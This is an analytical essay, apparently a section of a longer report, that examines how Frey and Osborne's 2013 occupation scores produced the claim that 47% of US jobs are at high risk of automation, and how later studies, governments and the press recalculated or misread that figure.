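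If a job consists of 20 tasks, and machines can certainly do 19 of them but certainly not the last, then machines can do 95% of the tasks. The correct score is still 0, because Frey and Osborne were estimating the probability that machines can do all of them. Similarly, the score of 0.009 for registered nurses is compatible with machines doing half of a nurse's tasks.

Each score is the probability that a whole occupation is automatable, not the share of its workers whose jobs are. Osborne and Frey explained that their approach treats all truck drivers as equal, so that when autonomous vehicles arrive, every driver becomes exposed. Truck drivers have a score of 0.79, which means a 79% chance that the work of all of them is automatable and a 21% chance that nobody's is. For postal clerks, the chance is 95%, though the post office may keep its clerks even if their work is automatable.

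## Adding up employment: how the scores became 47%

To turn the 702 scores into a single figure, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into three groups, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7, and added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. This is how the 138.44 million jobs divide:

| Group | Occupations | Share of occupations | Share of jobs | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 and above) | 320 | 46% | 47% | 65 million |
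| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 145 | 21% | 19% | 26 million |
| Low (below 0.3) | 237 | 34% | 33% | 46 million |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. Weighting by employment made little difference, since a plain count of occupations would have put 46% at high risk. This is because the average occupation happens to be a similar size in all three groups, between about 180,000 and 200,000 jobs.

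The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its table *Occupations with the largest job growth* gives a 2010 total of 143.07 million jobs, which equals the jobs Frey and Osborne included plus those they left out. Their appendix has no scores for the "All Other" categories or for nursing assistants, a large occupation. The omissions can't have affected the result much. The high-risk share would be 48.7% if all the missing jobs were at high risk and 45.5% if none were.

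### A few very large occupations

The average occupation has about 197,000 jobs, so moving one that size across the 0.7 line changes the 47% figure by 0.14 percentage points. Some occupations are far larger. In the table below, the counts for retail salespersons, cashiers and waiters come from another Bureau of Labor Statistics table, *The 30 occupations with the largest projected number of total job openings*. The other counts come from the Bureau's *Retail salespersons* (2011), which uses a survey that excludes the self-employed and gives slightly different counts.

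| Occupation | Score | Hand label | Jobs in 2010 | Percentage points of the 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | none | 4.26 million | 3.1 |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 1 | 3.36 million | 2.4 |
| General office clerks | 0.96 | none | 2.79 million | 2.0 |
| Combined food preparation and serving workers | 0.92 | none | 2.69 million | 1.9 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0.94 | 0 | 2.26 million | 1.6 |
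| Hand labourers and freight movers | 0.85 | none | 2.02 million | 1.5 |
| Secretaries (not legal, medical or executive) | 0.96 | none | 1.84 million | 1.3 |

These seven occupations, 1% of the 702, account for nearly 14 of the 47 percentage points. If retail salespersons alone scored below 0.7, the headline figure would be 44%. If cashiers and general office clerks did too, it would be just under 40%. Scores that are too low matter as much. Customer service representatives (0.55) and janitors (0.66) each have over 2 million jobs, and counting both as high risk would raise the figure to 50%.

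The labellers judged only two of the seven occupations, and the classifier reversed their judgement on one of them, waiters. The other five, which nobody had labelled, account for almost 10 of the 47 percentage points.

The score for retail salespersons affects the total more than any other because theirs is the largest occupation in the country. Early in their paper, Frey and Osborne argued that machines would soon do legal writing and truck driving but not persuading. Persuading customers is part of a salesperson's job, yet retail salespersons scored higher than truck drivers, who scored 0.79. Frey and Osborne gave examples to defend the high scores in sales, but retail salespersons were not among them.

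An odd-looking score for one occupation may have little effect on the 47% figure. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, objects that airline pilots scored only 0.18 while industrial truck operators scored 0.93, although autopilots already do most of the flying and an Airbus pilot flies manually for only about 3.5 minutes per flight. This is a reasonable objection to the ranking, but there are too few pilots for their score to change the total noticeably. It is more useful to check the scores for jobs in shops, offices and restaurants first, because they employ many more people.

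The total also depends on which workers are counted and when. Applying the same scores to 2012 employment, from the survey that omits the self-employed, gives a high-risk share of 49%. Many farmers are self-employed, and farm managers score only 0.047, so leaving them out raises the share. The mix of occupations also changes over time. The Bureau expected the number of retail salespersons to grow by 706,800 between 2010 and 2020, more than any other occupation except registered nurses. Frey and Osborne kept to the 2010 mix because, they said, such projections assume normal technological progress, whereas they were considering possible breakthroughs.

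### Moving the cut-off

Frey and Osborne gave no reason for choosing 0.7. The two cut-offs, 0.3 and 0.7, are equally far from 0.5 and leave a middle group for doubtful cases, but the same is true of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.2 and 0.8.

Frey and Osborne's paper doesn't list employment by occupation, so the employment shares below are estimates, except at 0.7. They are based on the actual size of the ten largest occupations and the assumption that the other occupations within each of the three risk groups are equally large. For comparison, the last column shows a bell curve with an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

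| Cut-off | Share of occupations at or above it | Estimated share of jobs | Share with a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 59% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 54% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 47% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 41% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 30% | 1% |

Moving the cut-off reclassifies only the occupations with scores between the old cut-off and the new one. A two-peaked distribution has few occupations in the middle, so moving a cut-off there doesn't change the total much, whereas it reclassifies a large share of occupations when most scores cluster around a single central peak. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the estimated share of jobs above it by 12 points in the 2013 scores, but would lower it by 46 or 47 points in the bell curve.

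The high-risk share of employment is more sensitive to the cut-off above 0.7, because many scores cluster near the top of the range. Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the share by about 17 points, to 30%. Lowering it to 0.5, so that high risk means more likely than not to be automatable, raises the share to 59%. Both definitions use the same 702 scores and are at least as reasonable as the one behind the 47%.

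### What the average score would give

A cut-off discards most of the information in the scores. Aircraft mechanics, at 0.71, and telemarketers, at 0.99, both count in full towards the 47%, while delivery drivers, at 0.69, don't count at all. Averaging the scores avoids this. Placing each score at the midpoint of its tenth of the scale gives an average of about 0.54 across the 702 occupations, and weighting by employment barely changes it.

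If the scores are calibrated, the average is also the expected share of jobs in automatable occupations. The high-risk group has an average score of about 0.89, so nearly 58 million of its 65 million jobs would be in automatable occupations. The medium group would add nearly 14 million and the low group under 4 million, for a total of about 75 million, or 54% of all jobs.

The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations scored as having at least a 70% chance of being automatable. It is therefore not an estimate of how many jobs are automatable, even if every score is right, and the scores imply a higher figure for that. Osborne and Frey blurred this distinction in 2018 when they wrote that their study suggested "47% of jobs are automatable from a technological capabilities point of view".

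Neither figure came with a margin of error. Mistakes in the scores can add up because the occupations aren't independent of one another. Cashiers, retail salespersons, waiters and fast-food workers together have over 12 million jobs, and whether machines can replace them depends partly on how well a machine can serve customers. If machines can't do that well enough, several of the largest scores are wrong at once. If the occupations were independent, mistakes would largely cancel out, and the 54% would be uncertain by only a few points.

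### Pay and education

Frey and Osborne also plotted each occupation's median wage and its share of workers with at least a bachelor's degree against its score. Both fall steeply as the score rises. In the 2012 data, high-risk occupations have 49% of American jobs but only 35% of total wages, while low-risk occupations have 30% of the jobs and 49% of the wages. The average wage in the low-risk group is therefore more than twice that in the high-risk group.

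Frey and Osborne interpreted this as a break with the past. In the nineteenth century, factories replaced skilled artisans with machines and less skilled workers. Two men in an artisan shop needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough, whereas 52 workers in a mechanised factory, each doing a narrow part of the job, needed 3.75 hours of labour in total. In the late twentieth century, computers mostly replaced middle-income workers, and employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Frey and Osborne predicted that the next wave would mainly affect low-wage, low-skill jobs and that those workers would need to acquire creative and social skills.

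The gradient partly results from how Frey and Osborne built the scores. Originality, negotiation and persuasion lower an occupation's score, and jobs that need them tend to pay well and employ graduates. Manual dexterity, which many low-paid jobs need, doesn't lower the score. If cleaning, serving and carrying are harder to automate than the scores imply, the gradient should be flatter and the predicted break with the past less clear.

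There are also many exceptions. Accountants and budget analysts score 0.94 and nuclear reactor operators 0.95, although all of them earn well. Childcare workers are poorly paid but score 0.084.

The gradient doesn't show that low-paid workers will lose their jobs first, either, because the scores don't account for wages. An employer saves less by replacing a low-paid worker than a high-paid one, so the financial incentive to automate is often weakest where the scores are highest.

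### Applying the American scores abroad

Researchers in other countries soon produced their own figures, mostly by applying the 702 American scores to their own country's mix of occupations, as Wolters describes. This did not require them to label any occupations or train a classifier. The main technical step is matching the American occupation codes to the other country's codes.

*Computerization Threatens One-Third of Finnish and Norwegian Employment* (2015) found that about a third of employment in each country was highly susceptible to computerisation, with manufacturing and the private sector more threatened than services and the public sector. For an earlier version covering only Finland, the researchers used conversion tables to move the scores from the American occupational classification to the international one, which left 410 occupations covering 92% of Finnish employment. They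 then added up 2011 employment using the same cut-offs and found a high-risk share of 36%, compared with 49% for the United States in 2012.

Part of that gap comes from the conversion. Where several American occupations matched one international code, the researchers took the plain average of their scores. Freight handlers, for example, got the average of four American occupations, with scores from 0.07 for aircraft cargo supervisors to 0.85 for hand labourers. The supervisors counted as much as the labourers, although there are far fewer supervisors. This averaging pulls scores towards the middle, which takes some occupations out of the high-risk group.

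The researchers measured the effect by applying the same conversion to the American data. The American share fell from 49.2% to 45.4%, so the conversion accounted for almost 4 points of the original 13.5-point gap. The remaining 10 points or so reflect different mixes of jobs. The gap was much wider in services, where 29% of Finnish and 48% of American jobs were at high risk, than in manufacturing, construction and energy, where the shares were 50% and 58%.

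Matching codes can also give a large occupation a score meant for a different one. Finland's health care assistants got the American score for psychiatric aides, 0.47, because nursing assistants had no American score.

Applying the American scores to another country assumes that each occupation involves the same work there, as the Finnish researchers acknowledged. The nine O*NET measures describe American workers. If Finnish banks have already moved most routine transactions online, their remaining tellers may spend their time on advice and complaints, and the American score of 0.98 would be too high for them. In a country where shop assistants also order stock, keep the accounts and repair the goods, the American score for retail salespersons would cover only part of the job.

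Because the same occupation scores are used everywhere, differences between places can reflect only their mix of occupations and how those occupations were matched to the scores. Nordregio's *Share of jobs at “high risk” of automation* (2020) maps the high-risk share for every Nordic municipality, with an average of 32.1%. A municipality above that average has a larger share of its jobs in high-scoring occupations. The map can't show whether employers there organise the work differently or already use more machines.

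According to Wolters, such studies put around a third of jobs at high risk in Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but 59% in Germany. Germany's mix of jobs may explain some of the difference, but the Finnish test shows that the choice of classification alone can shift a country's figure by several points. Similar national figures don't confirm one another, because they all rely on the same 70 hand labels, and a wrong label for accountants, for example, would affect the total in every country that employs them.

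Coelli and Borland list further applications to Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries. The assumption that an occupation involves the same work as in the United States is weakest for the developing countries. American farm workers score 0.87, but that score is for work on American farms, with their machinery and field sizes. A labourer on a small, unmechanised farm does different tasks on less regular ground. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, argues that further attempts to count jobs at risk in such economies hold little promise, and that researchers should instead study the wider effects of technology on trade, industry and politics. That seems right for counts made by matching occupation codes, because better employment data would not correct a score based on different work.

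## Scoring individual jobs instead of whole occupations

Applying the American scores abroad assumes that an occupation involves the same work in every country. The 2013 method already assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same work within the United States, so every general office clerk there has a score of 0.96. But one clerk may enter invoices all day, while another also trains new staff and deals with angry customers. Frey and Osborne counted work as automatable only if machines could do all of it, so the first clerk's job might qualify when the second's doesn't. Giving every clerk the same score can therefore misstate how many jobs machines could take over completely.

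### An invented occupation

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks. Forty only process standard claims. The other sixty spend half their time on a task that is hard to automate: twenty calm down angry customers, twenty train new staff and twenty negotiate with garages. Let a job's latent score be 3 minus 5 times the share of time spent on hard-to-automate tasks, and convert it to a probability with the logistic curve.

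| What the model scores | Score | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk with the median time on each task | 0.95 | 100 |
| A clerk with the mean time on each task | 0.82 | 100 |
| Each clerk separately | 0.95 for 40 clerks, 0.62 for 60 | 40 |

The average of the 100 individual scores is 0.75, so the occupation looks high-risk however one summarises it, yet most of its jobs score below the 0.7 cut-off. The median is the most misleading summary. Eighty of the clerks never calm customers, eighty never train anyone and eighty never negotiate, so the median time on each of these tasks is zero. A clerk described by these medians would do no hard tasks, although most of the actual clerks do at least one.

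Scoring whole occupations can also undercount high-risk jobs. If ninety of the clerks had a hard task, the mean profile would score 0.68. The occupation would no longer count as high-risk, and the total would leave out ten jobs that consist entirely of standard claims.

### Linking the 2013 scores to individual workers

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim, tried to score individual jobs in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They looked for a statistical link between the 2013 scores and what American workers reported in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, but collected no new judgements about what machines can do.

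The American data included only two-digit occupation codes, which are broad groups, so each worker could have any of several 2013 scores. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. They copied each worker once for every score that the worker's code allowed, and gave the copies equal weight.
2. They fitted a regression that predicted the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics, keeping predictions between 0% and 100%.
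3. They compared each copy's score with the prediction for that worker, and gave more weight to the copies that came closer.
4. They refitted the regression with the new weights and continued until the weights settled.

The effect of the reweighting depends on whether the printed formula for the weights uses scores from 0 to 1 or percentages, which the paper leaves unclear. Take a worker with a predicted score of 0.8 and possible scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With scores from 0 to 1, the three copies of the worker get weights of 36%, 35% and 29%, so the worker gets roughly the average of the three scores. With percentages, practically all the weight goes to 0.9. Averaging would pull scores towards the middle, even if everyone in an occupation did the same work. Picking the closest score would favour whatever agreed with the model's own predictions.

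The regression used 25 measures of tasks. PIAAC records how often people do a task, and Arntz and colleagues turned these answers into shares of working time. "Less than once a month", for example, became 1/30, and they divided each figure by the worker's total for all the tasks. This treats a phone call that takes five minutes a day like a sewing job that takes five hours a day. They also included sex, age, education, test results, income, firm size and several other characteristics of the worker or the job. These are some of the estimated effects:

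| Variable | Change in latent score |
|---|---|
| Selling, 10 points more of working time | +0.28 |
| Using fingers or hands, 10 points more | +0.11 |
| Training others, 10 points more | −0.29 |
| Influencing people, 10 points more | −0.45 |
| Giving presentations, 10 points more | −0.49 |
| Job requires higher education | −0.48 |
| Worker has a high rather than a low level of education | −0.50 |
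| Worker is a woman | −0.03 |

Selling and manual work raise a job's score because the 2013 scores were high for shop assistants and many manual workers. The model takes those scores as given and assumes that the differences between occupations also apply between jobs in the same occupation. For example, occupations with many presentations tend to have low scores, so a clerk who gives presentations gets a lower score than one who doesn't. This may be right, but no expert had judged either clerk's job.

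With this model, 9% of American workers had a score of at least 70%. The average across 21 OECD countries was 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany, Austria and Spain. Most of the differences between countries came from workers in the same occupation scoring differently in different countries. Austria's share, for instance, was 3.2 points higher than the American share, and differences in the mix of occupations explained none of that gap.

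Arntz and colleagues illustrated their argument with data on two occupations from another American survey, which had detailed occupation codes. Bookkeeping clerks have a 2013 score of 0.98, but only 24% of them have jobs that involve neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespersons, who score 0.92, only 4% do. Only the bookkeepers are a good example of variation within an occupation, because 96% of the salespersons are alike in this respect. If face-to-face contact prevents automation, the salespersons' score is wrong for the occupation as a whole, which is clear without looking at individual jobs. But contact with customers isn't always an obstacle, since cashiers have plenty of it and the labellers considered them automatable.

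### Why the comparison starts at 38%

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2017) tested whether the gap between 47% and 9% came from the new data and model or from differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation. When the researchers assigned every worker the median tasks for their occupation, as reported in PIAAC, their model put 38% of jobs at high risk. When they used each worker's own tasks, the share fell to 9%.

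Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019), in *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, attribute the 9 points between 47% and 38% to data and method, and the 29 points between 38% and 9% to variation within occupations. They measure that variation from 38% because that figure comes from the same survey and model as the 9%. They argue that it arises because workers in seemingly automatable occupations specialise in different tasks that are hard to automate, as the claims clerks in the invented example do.

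This is the best evidence in the dispute that variation within occupations matters, but the 29 points depend on the use of medians. In a model that adds up weighted measures, an occupation's mean profile gets the average latent score of its workers, so replacing it with the individual workers raises some scores and lowers others. A median profile can leave out hard tasks altogether, so replacing it lowers most scores. Presenting, programming and reading books all lower the score, and in the 2016 data each has a standard deviation larger than its mean, which suggests that a minority of workers do most of them. O*NET publishes average ratings, so means would have been closer to the 2013 method and would probably have produced a smaller drop. The effect of medians also varies between studies. In Stephany and Lorenz's fractional model for Austria, replacing median profiles with individual workers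 changed the high-risk share by only 8 points.

The average score also suggests that the method matters. American workers average 38% in the 2016 model (matching the 38% above only by coincidence), while the 2013 scores average about 54% when weighted by employment. Differences between workers in the same occupation can't explain this gap. If the regression used the usual logistic form, its predictions have the same average as the scores it was fitted to, so the workers in the sample must have received lower 2013 scores to begin with. One possible reason is that the matching initially gave small occupations the same weight as large ones in the same broad group.

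### Going back to the 70 labels

In *Automation, skills use and training*, a study for the OECD, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) kept closer to the original method by going back to the 70 hand labels rather than starting from the 702 finished scores, as Arntz and colleagues had. They chose survey questions that corresponded to the three bottlenecks and trained a new model to predict the labels from workers' answers. According to Quintini's 2019 conference slides, also titled *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, they used the Canadian sample because its four-digit occupation codes distinguish about 440 occupations, which let them match workers to the labelled occupations much more precisely. They then applied the model to 32 countries.

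They found that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% probability of automation, and another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The median probability was 48%. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, with 25% in Slovenia and 23% in Greece, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here are the countries safest from a robot job revolution* (2018). The median worker in Slovakia faced a 62% probability, according to bne IntelliNews' *Slovak workers most likely to be replaced by robots, says OECD study*.

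The OECD figure for the United States was 10%, very close to the 9% that Arntz and colleagues had found. For some other countries the two studies disagree widely:

| Country | Arntz and colleagues (2016) | Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 10% |
| Norway | 10% | 6% |
| Slovakia | 11% | 33% |

The two methods put Slovakia's share at 11% and 33%, which should not happen if they measure the same differences between jobs. The close match for the United States may therefore be partly luck. However, repeating the OECD method gives stable totals. *Who is at risk of automation?* (Temizel, 2020), a master's thesis that aimed to improve the choice of training data, again found about 14% across 33 countries and 10% for the United States.

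### What happens to the two peaks

In both studies the scores move towards the middle. Arntz and colleagues found that the two peaks of the American distribution remained but shifted to less extreme values. The change at the upper end is even bigger in the OECD study. In the 2013 study, 12% of occupations scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and 46% scored 0.7 or more. In the OECD study, 32% of jobs fell in the first range and 14% in the second.

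The two OECD shares add up to 46% of jobs, or 210 million, which is the "nearly half" in The Economist's headline *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*. With a cut-off of 0.5, the 2013 scores put an estimated 59% of American jobs at risk. The two studies cover different countries, but this 13-point gap is much smaller than the 33-point gap between 47% and 14%. Much of the apparent disagreement is about whether jobs that both methods score above 0.5 should get 0.6 or 0.9.

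Scores can move towards the middle because jobs really are mixed, or because a survey predicts the labels badly. If workers' answers were unrelated to the labels, the model would give everyone the same score, roughly the share of workers whose occupation had the label 1. If that share were about one half, as it is among the 70 occupations, nobody would be classed as high risk, however easy their jobs were to automate. PIAAC's questions about how often people do something are less specific than O*NET's scales, so worse prediction may explain some of the fall from 47% to 14%.

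### The 2018 dispute

Osborne and Frey responded to both studies in April 2018. They agreed that data on individual workers had merits, but said the two estimates seemed "extremely low" and raised several objections.

They objected most strongly to the 2016 model's use of personal characteristics. They wrote that it implied a female taxi driver with a PhD was less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who had been driving for decades. Under the published coefficients, if a man with little education scores 0.70, an otherwise identical woman would score 0.69. The same man would score 0.59 with a high level of education, and 0.52 if he also had a higher income, which the paper's descriptive statistics treat as a yes/no variable.

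Osborne and Frey are right that a driver's degree doesn't make the driving harder to automate. Education and pay could still be useful clues to tasks the survey doesn't cover, since a well-paid accountant probably handles more difficult cases than a poorly paid one. But the model can't separate these clues from irrelevant facts about the person.

The OECD study left out demographic variables, and Osborne and Frey suggested that this might explain why its share was 14% rather than 9%. But those two figures cover different sets of countries. For the United States alone, the OECD study's share is 10%, compared with 9% in the study that included demographic variables, so those variables probably aren't the main reason the American estimate is low.

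### Did anyone show the variation?

Osborne and Frey also complained that the OECD study attributed its lower figure to differences within occupations without showing them. They asked for a breakdown of exposed workers by occupation and doubted that truck drivers' tasks could differ enough to explain a gap between 14% and 47%. They said two or three occupations might account for the whole 14%. Their own 47% figure also depends heavily on a few very large occupations.

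This criticism of the OECD study seems fair. It applies less to Arntz and colleagues, who had published their comparison of 38% and 9% the year before and had put American scores by occupation online. But they had not shown how the drop varied between occupations. We expect it to be small for truck drivers and larger for bookkeepers or secretaries, whose duties depend more on the employer.

In their 2019 chapter, Arntz and colleagues also cite research on how German jobs changed between 1979 and 1999. Nearly all of the decline in routine cognitive tasks came from changes in the work done within occupations, and less than 1% came from a fall in the share of workers in occupations that relied on those tasks. This shows that occupations can change a lot over twenty years, but it doesn't measure how much the work of people in the same occupation differs at any one time.

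### Firms can rearrange the work

Osborne and Frey argued that firms will simplify work to make use of a new machine, even if workers in the same occupation do different tasks. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different jobs depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. Agriculture employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now.

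This objection is valid because counting jobs one by one ignores how an employer could redistribute tasks. In the invented insurance company, only 40 of the 100 jobs consist entirely of standard claims. But the other 60 clerks also spend half their time on standard claims, so their hard tasks add up to 30 full-time jobs. The insurer could give all the hard tasks to 30 people and automate the remaining 70 jobs. The individual count of 40 is therefore too low, though the occupation-level count of 100 is still too high.

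Rearranging work has costs, and some tasks are hard to separate. For example, a clerk may need to have handled a claim to be able to calm the customer. The tractor also transformed farm employment without doing everything a labourer did, so it fits poorly with a method that requires machines to do every task.

Given the same flexibility, Arntz and colleagues instead expect workers to move towards the tasks that machines can't do, as bank tellers did when cash machines took over part of their work. Which outcome occurs depends on costs and demand, which none of the three estimates includes.

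### Comparing the models by AUC

Osborne and Frey's last main argument was that their model had a higher AUC than the OECD's linear model. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so a higher AUC doesn't show how many scores should be above 0.7.

The comparison is also uneven because Frey and Osborne's model predicts an occupation's label from its average profile, while the OECD model predicts it from one worker's answers. Every worker in an occupation has the same label, so a cashier who spends most of the week training staff is still labelled automatable. Giving that cashier a low score lowers the model's AUC, even though scoring individual jobs is meant to identify such workers. The more workers in the same occupation differ, the harder it is for a worker-level model to get a high AUC. We would therefore expect a lower AUC if the OECD were right about variation within occupations, but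 a poor model would also produce one.

### The replies

Arnold, Arntz and colleagues published *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (2018) ten days after Osborne and Frey's article. They again reported the fall from 38% to 9% and again explained it by saying that workers specialise. They didn't mention the objections about sex and education, the simplification of tasks or the AUC.

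The 2019 chapter by Arntz and colleagues comes closer to an answer. It argues that the choice of data and model can't explain the gap, because other researchers found similarly low shares with different data and models. It cites the OECD's 10% for the United States and Pouliakas's *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018), which used a different survey and put 14% of workers in the European Union at high risk. This somewhat weakens the objection about personal characteristics, because the OECD model didn't use them. But all these studies replaced O*NET's descriptions with workers' survey answers, so they could share a weakness if such answers predict the labels poorly.

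Arntz and colleagues also cite a more independent German study by Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes, who classified 8,000 tasks by hand as automatable or not and calculated the share of automatable tasks in about 4,000 occupations. They put 15% of German workers at high risk, close to the 12% that Arntz and colleagues had found for Germany. But the share of tasks that can be automated is a different quantity from the probability that machines can do the whole job, so the two figures could agree by chance.

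### The same 70 labels

The 47%, 9% and 14% estimates all rely on the judgements that Frey and Osborne's group made about 70 occupations. The three studies use different methods to turn those judgements into a share of jobs, so comparing their results doesn't test whether the judgements were right.

Detailed data about individual workers can't correct a wrong label. A worker-level model can identify accountants whose answers resemble those of people in occupations labelled 0, but it can't show that accountants as a group should have been labelled 0. To find that out, somebody would have to collect new judgements about what machines can do, or test the machines on the work.

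## Reporting the figure: how governments and the press read 47%

Within about three years of the 2013 paper, economists at several public institutions had used its scores to produce their own figures. Haldane (2015), then chief economist of the Bank of England, estimated in *Labour's share*, a speech to the Trades Union Congress, that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk of automation. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* put the share of jobs susceptible to automation in developing countries at two thirds. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, gave a probability of automation of 0.83 for occupations paying under $20 an hour and 0.04 for those paying over $40.

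None of these institutions repeated the calculation behind the 47%:

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US, 47% of jobs | Jobs in occupations scoring 0.7 or more, as a share of all jobs | Share of jobs in high-scoring occupations |
| US, 0.83, 0.31 and 0.04 by pay band | Median score of the occupations in each band | Score of a middling occupation in the band |
| UK, 15 million jobs | Each occupation's score times its number of workers, added up | Expected number of jobs in automatable occupations |
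| Developing countries, two thirds of jobs | Average score, weighted by employment | Expected share of jobs in automatable occupations |

The British and developing-country figures are sound estimates only if the scores are calibrated, and nobody has shown that they are.

### How 0.83 became 83% of jobs

The Council of Economic Advisers matched each occupation's score to its median hourly wage in 2010, sorted the occupations into three pay bands and took the median score in each. The middle band, from $20 to $40, had a median of 0.31. The Council's chart correctly labels these numbers as median probabilities, and they support its conclusion that easier-to-automate occupations pay less. But the Council also treated the scores as forecasts by describing them as "probabilities that an occupation will be automated into obsolescence".

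A median score can't show how many jobs are at high risk. Suppose a pay band contains five occupations, with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.95. The median is 0.83, and three of the five count as high risk. But if most of the workers are in the other two occupations, fewer than half of the jobs are at high risk.

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) repeated the same three numbers that December, but as shares of jobs. According to the text, automation would put pressure on "83 percent of jobs making less than $20 per hour", 31% of those in the middle band and 4% of those above $40. The new chart was titled "Share of Jobs with High Probability of Automation", although its axis was still labelled "Median Probability of Automation". This is a mistake, because a median of 0.04 in the top pay band could mean that none of the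 occupations there are high risk, or that nearly half are.

The Executive Office of the President also misdescribed the 47% in its December report. It wrote that a panel of experts had classified occupations by how likely it was that AI could replace them "over roughly the next decade or two", and it put 47% of jobs at risk of replacement "in this period". The labellers had given yes-or-no answers about existing equipment, for only 70 occupations, and the classifier produced the probabilities.

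The White House kept some caveats when it reported the 47%. It set the figure beside the 9% from Arntz and colleagues and described what would follow "if" threatened jobs were lost. It also noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6% of American jobs each quarter, while other businesses add slightly more. Spread evenly over 20 years, 47% would be about 0.6% a quarter, and over ten years about 1.2%. The comparison is helpful but a little too reassuring, because a cashier whose shop closes can apply to another shop, but that doesn't help if machines have taken over cashiers' work everywhere.

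The White House economists were more careful with an estimate of their own, explaining its method and limits, which they did not do for the 47% in the same document. They calculated that automated vehicles threatened or would substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million of the 3.7 million driving jobs. They weighted each driving occupation by how much of it the technology might replace, using 80% to 100% for heavy truck drivers and 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, who also look after children. They stated that the total left out new jobs and that the changes might take years or decades.

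Slides on the National Academies website, which use the Council's calculations, describe the scores more plainly as a "subjective, forward-looking measure". But the slides also list low reliance on manual dexterity as a feature of occupations that are easier to automate. In fact, the 2013 scores are higher, on average, for occupations that require more manual dexterity.

### Expected jobs in Britain and in developing countries

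Haldane used a British extension of the scores. With cut-offs at 33% and 66%, roughly a third of British jobs fell into each of the three risk groups. A British counterpart to the 47% would therefore have been about a third, or some 10 million jobs. Haldane's figure of 15 million came from multiplying each occupation's probability by its number of workers and adding up the results, without any cut-off. The same method gave 80 million jobs for the United States, compared with the 65 million that the 47% represents.

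Britain's share of exposed jobs was lower than America's by either method. But 15 million was just under half of all British jobs, so comparing it with the American 47% makes the two countries look about equally exposed. The words "up to" are also misleading, because 15 million is an expected number. If the scores were right, the true number could be above 15 million as easily as below it.

Haldane called the result a "broad brush estimate" of jobs that were "potentially automatable". He warned that such projections might be "far too pessimistic", because rising incomes had always created demand for new goods and new workers. But he introduced the scores as probabilities of automation "over the course of the next few decades", a time frame that is not part of the 2013 method. The Bank of England's summary of the speech, *Labour's share*, gives only "many millions" of jobs over several decades.

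The World Bank applied the American scores to each developing country's mix of jobs and took the average, so its figure of two thirds should be compared with the American average of about 54%, not with the 47%. The report's own range for the United States and Europe, 50% to 60%, is consistent with that American average. Its economists headed the chart "From a technological standpoint" and printed a second share for each country, adjusted for how slowly earlier technologies had spread there. They noted that only about a third of urban workers in a sample of developing countries used any digital technology at work, and that low wages make machines less profitable. They concluded that most developing countries should not worry about large net job losses in the short term. Adjusting for slow adoption doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that the scores describe American work.

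Others shortened the World Bank's message. Edwards (2016), in *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift*, reported that automation could threaten up to 85% of jobs in some developing countries and called this a "troubling prediction". Brookings' *Jobs and Automation* (2017) kept the points about wages and slow adoption but extended the two-thirds figure to "Africa and elsewhere", which contradicts the World Bank's lower range for rich countries.

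Britain's Taylor Review of modern working practices also drew on the 2013 study and fed into the government's Good Work Plan of 2018, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work*. This is evidence that the study reached people writing employment policy, but it doesn't show that the scores changed any particular policy, since concern about insecure work had other causes.

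### Headlines and the BBC's job calculator

On the day the White House published its median scores, some news outlets reported them as workers' personal risks of losing their jobs. The Washington Examiner (2016), under the headline *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs*, reported an "83 percent chance" that low-wage workers would lose their jobs to robots "in the years ahead". Fox 5 DC's *Automation, robots pose threat to low-wage paying jobs* gave people earning over $40 an hour a 4% chance of losing theirs. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, had encouraged this reading by telling reporters that the risk "varies enormously based on what your salary is". But a pay rise doesn't make a worker's job harder to automate, and some low-paid occupations, such as childcare, have very low scores.

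The Daily Signal's *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots* attacked the scores but accepted the same misreading of them. It reasonably called them speculative, under the subheading "Guesses In, Garbage Out", and argued, also reasonably, that machines would more likely take over some of a worker's tasks than the whole job. But it also objected that "the chances of your job being automated during your lifetime" were much lower than the Council's percentages, which did not estimate those chances.

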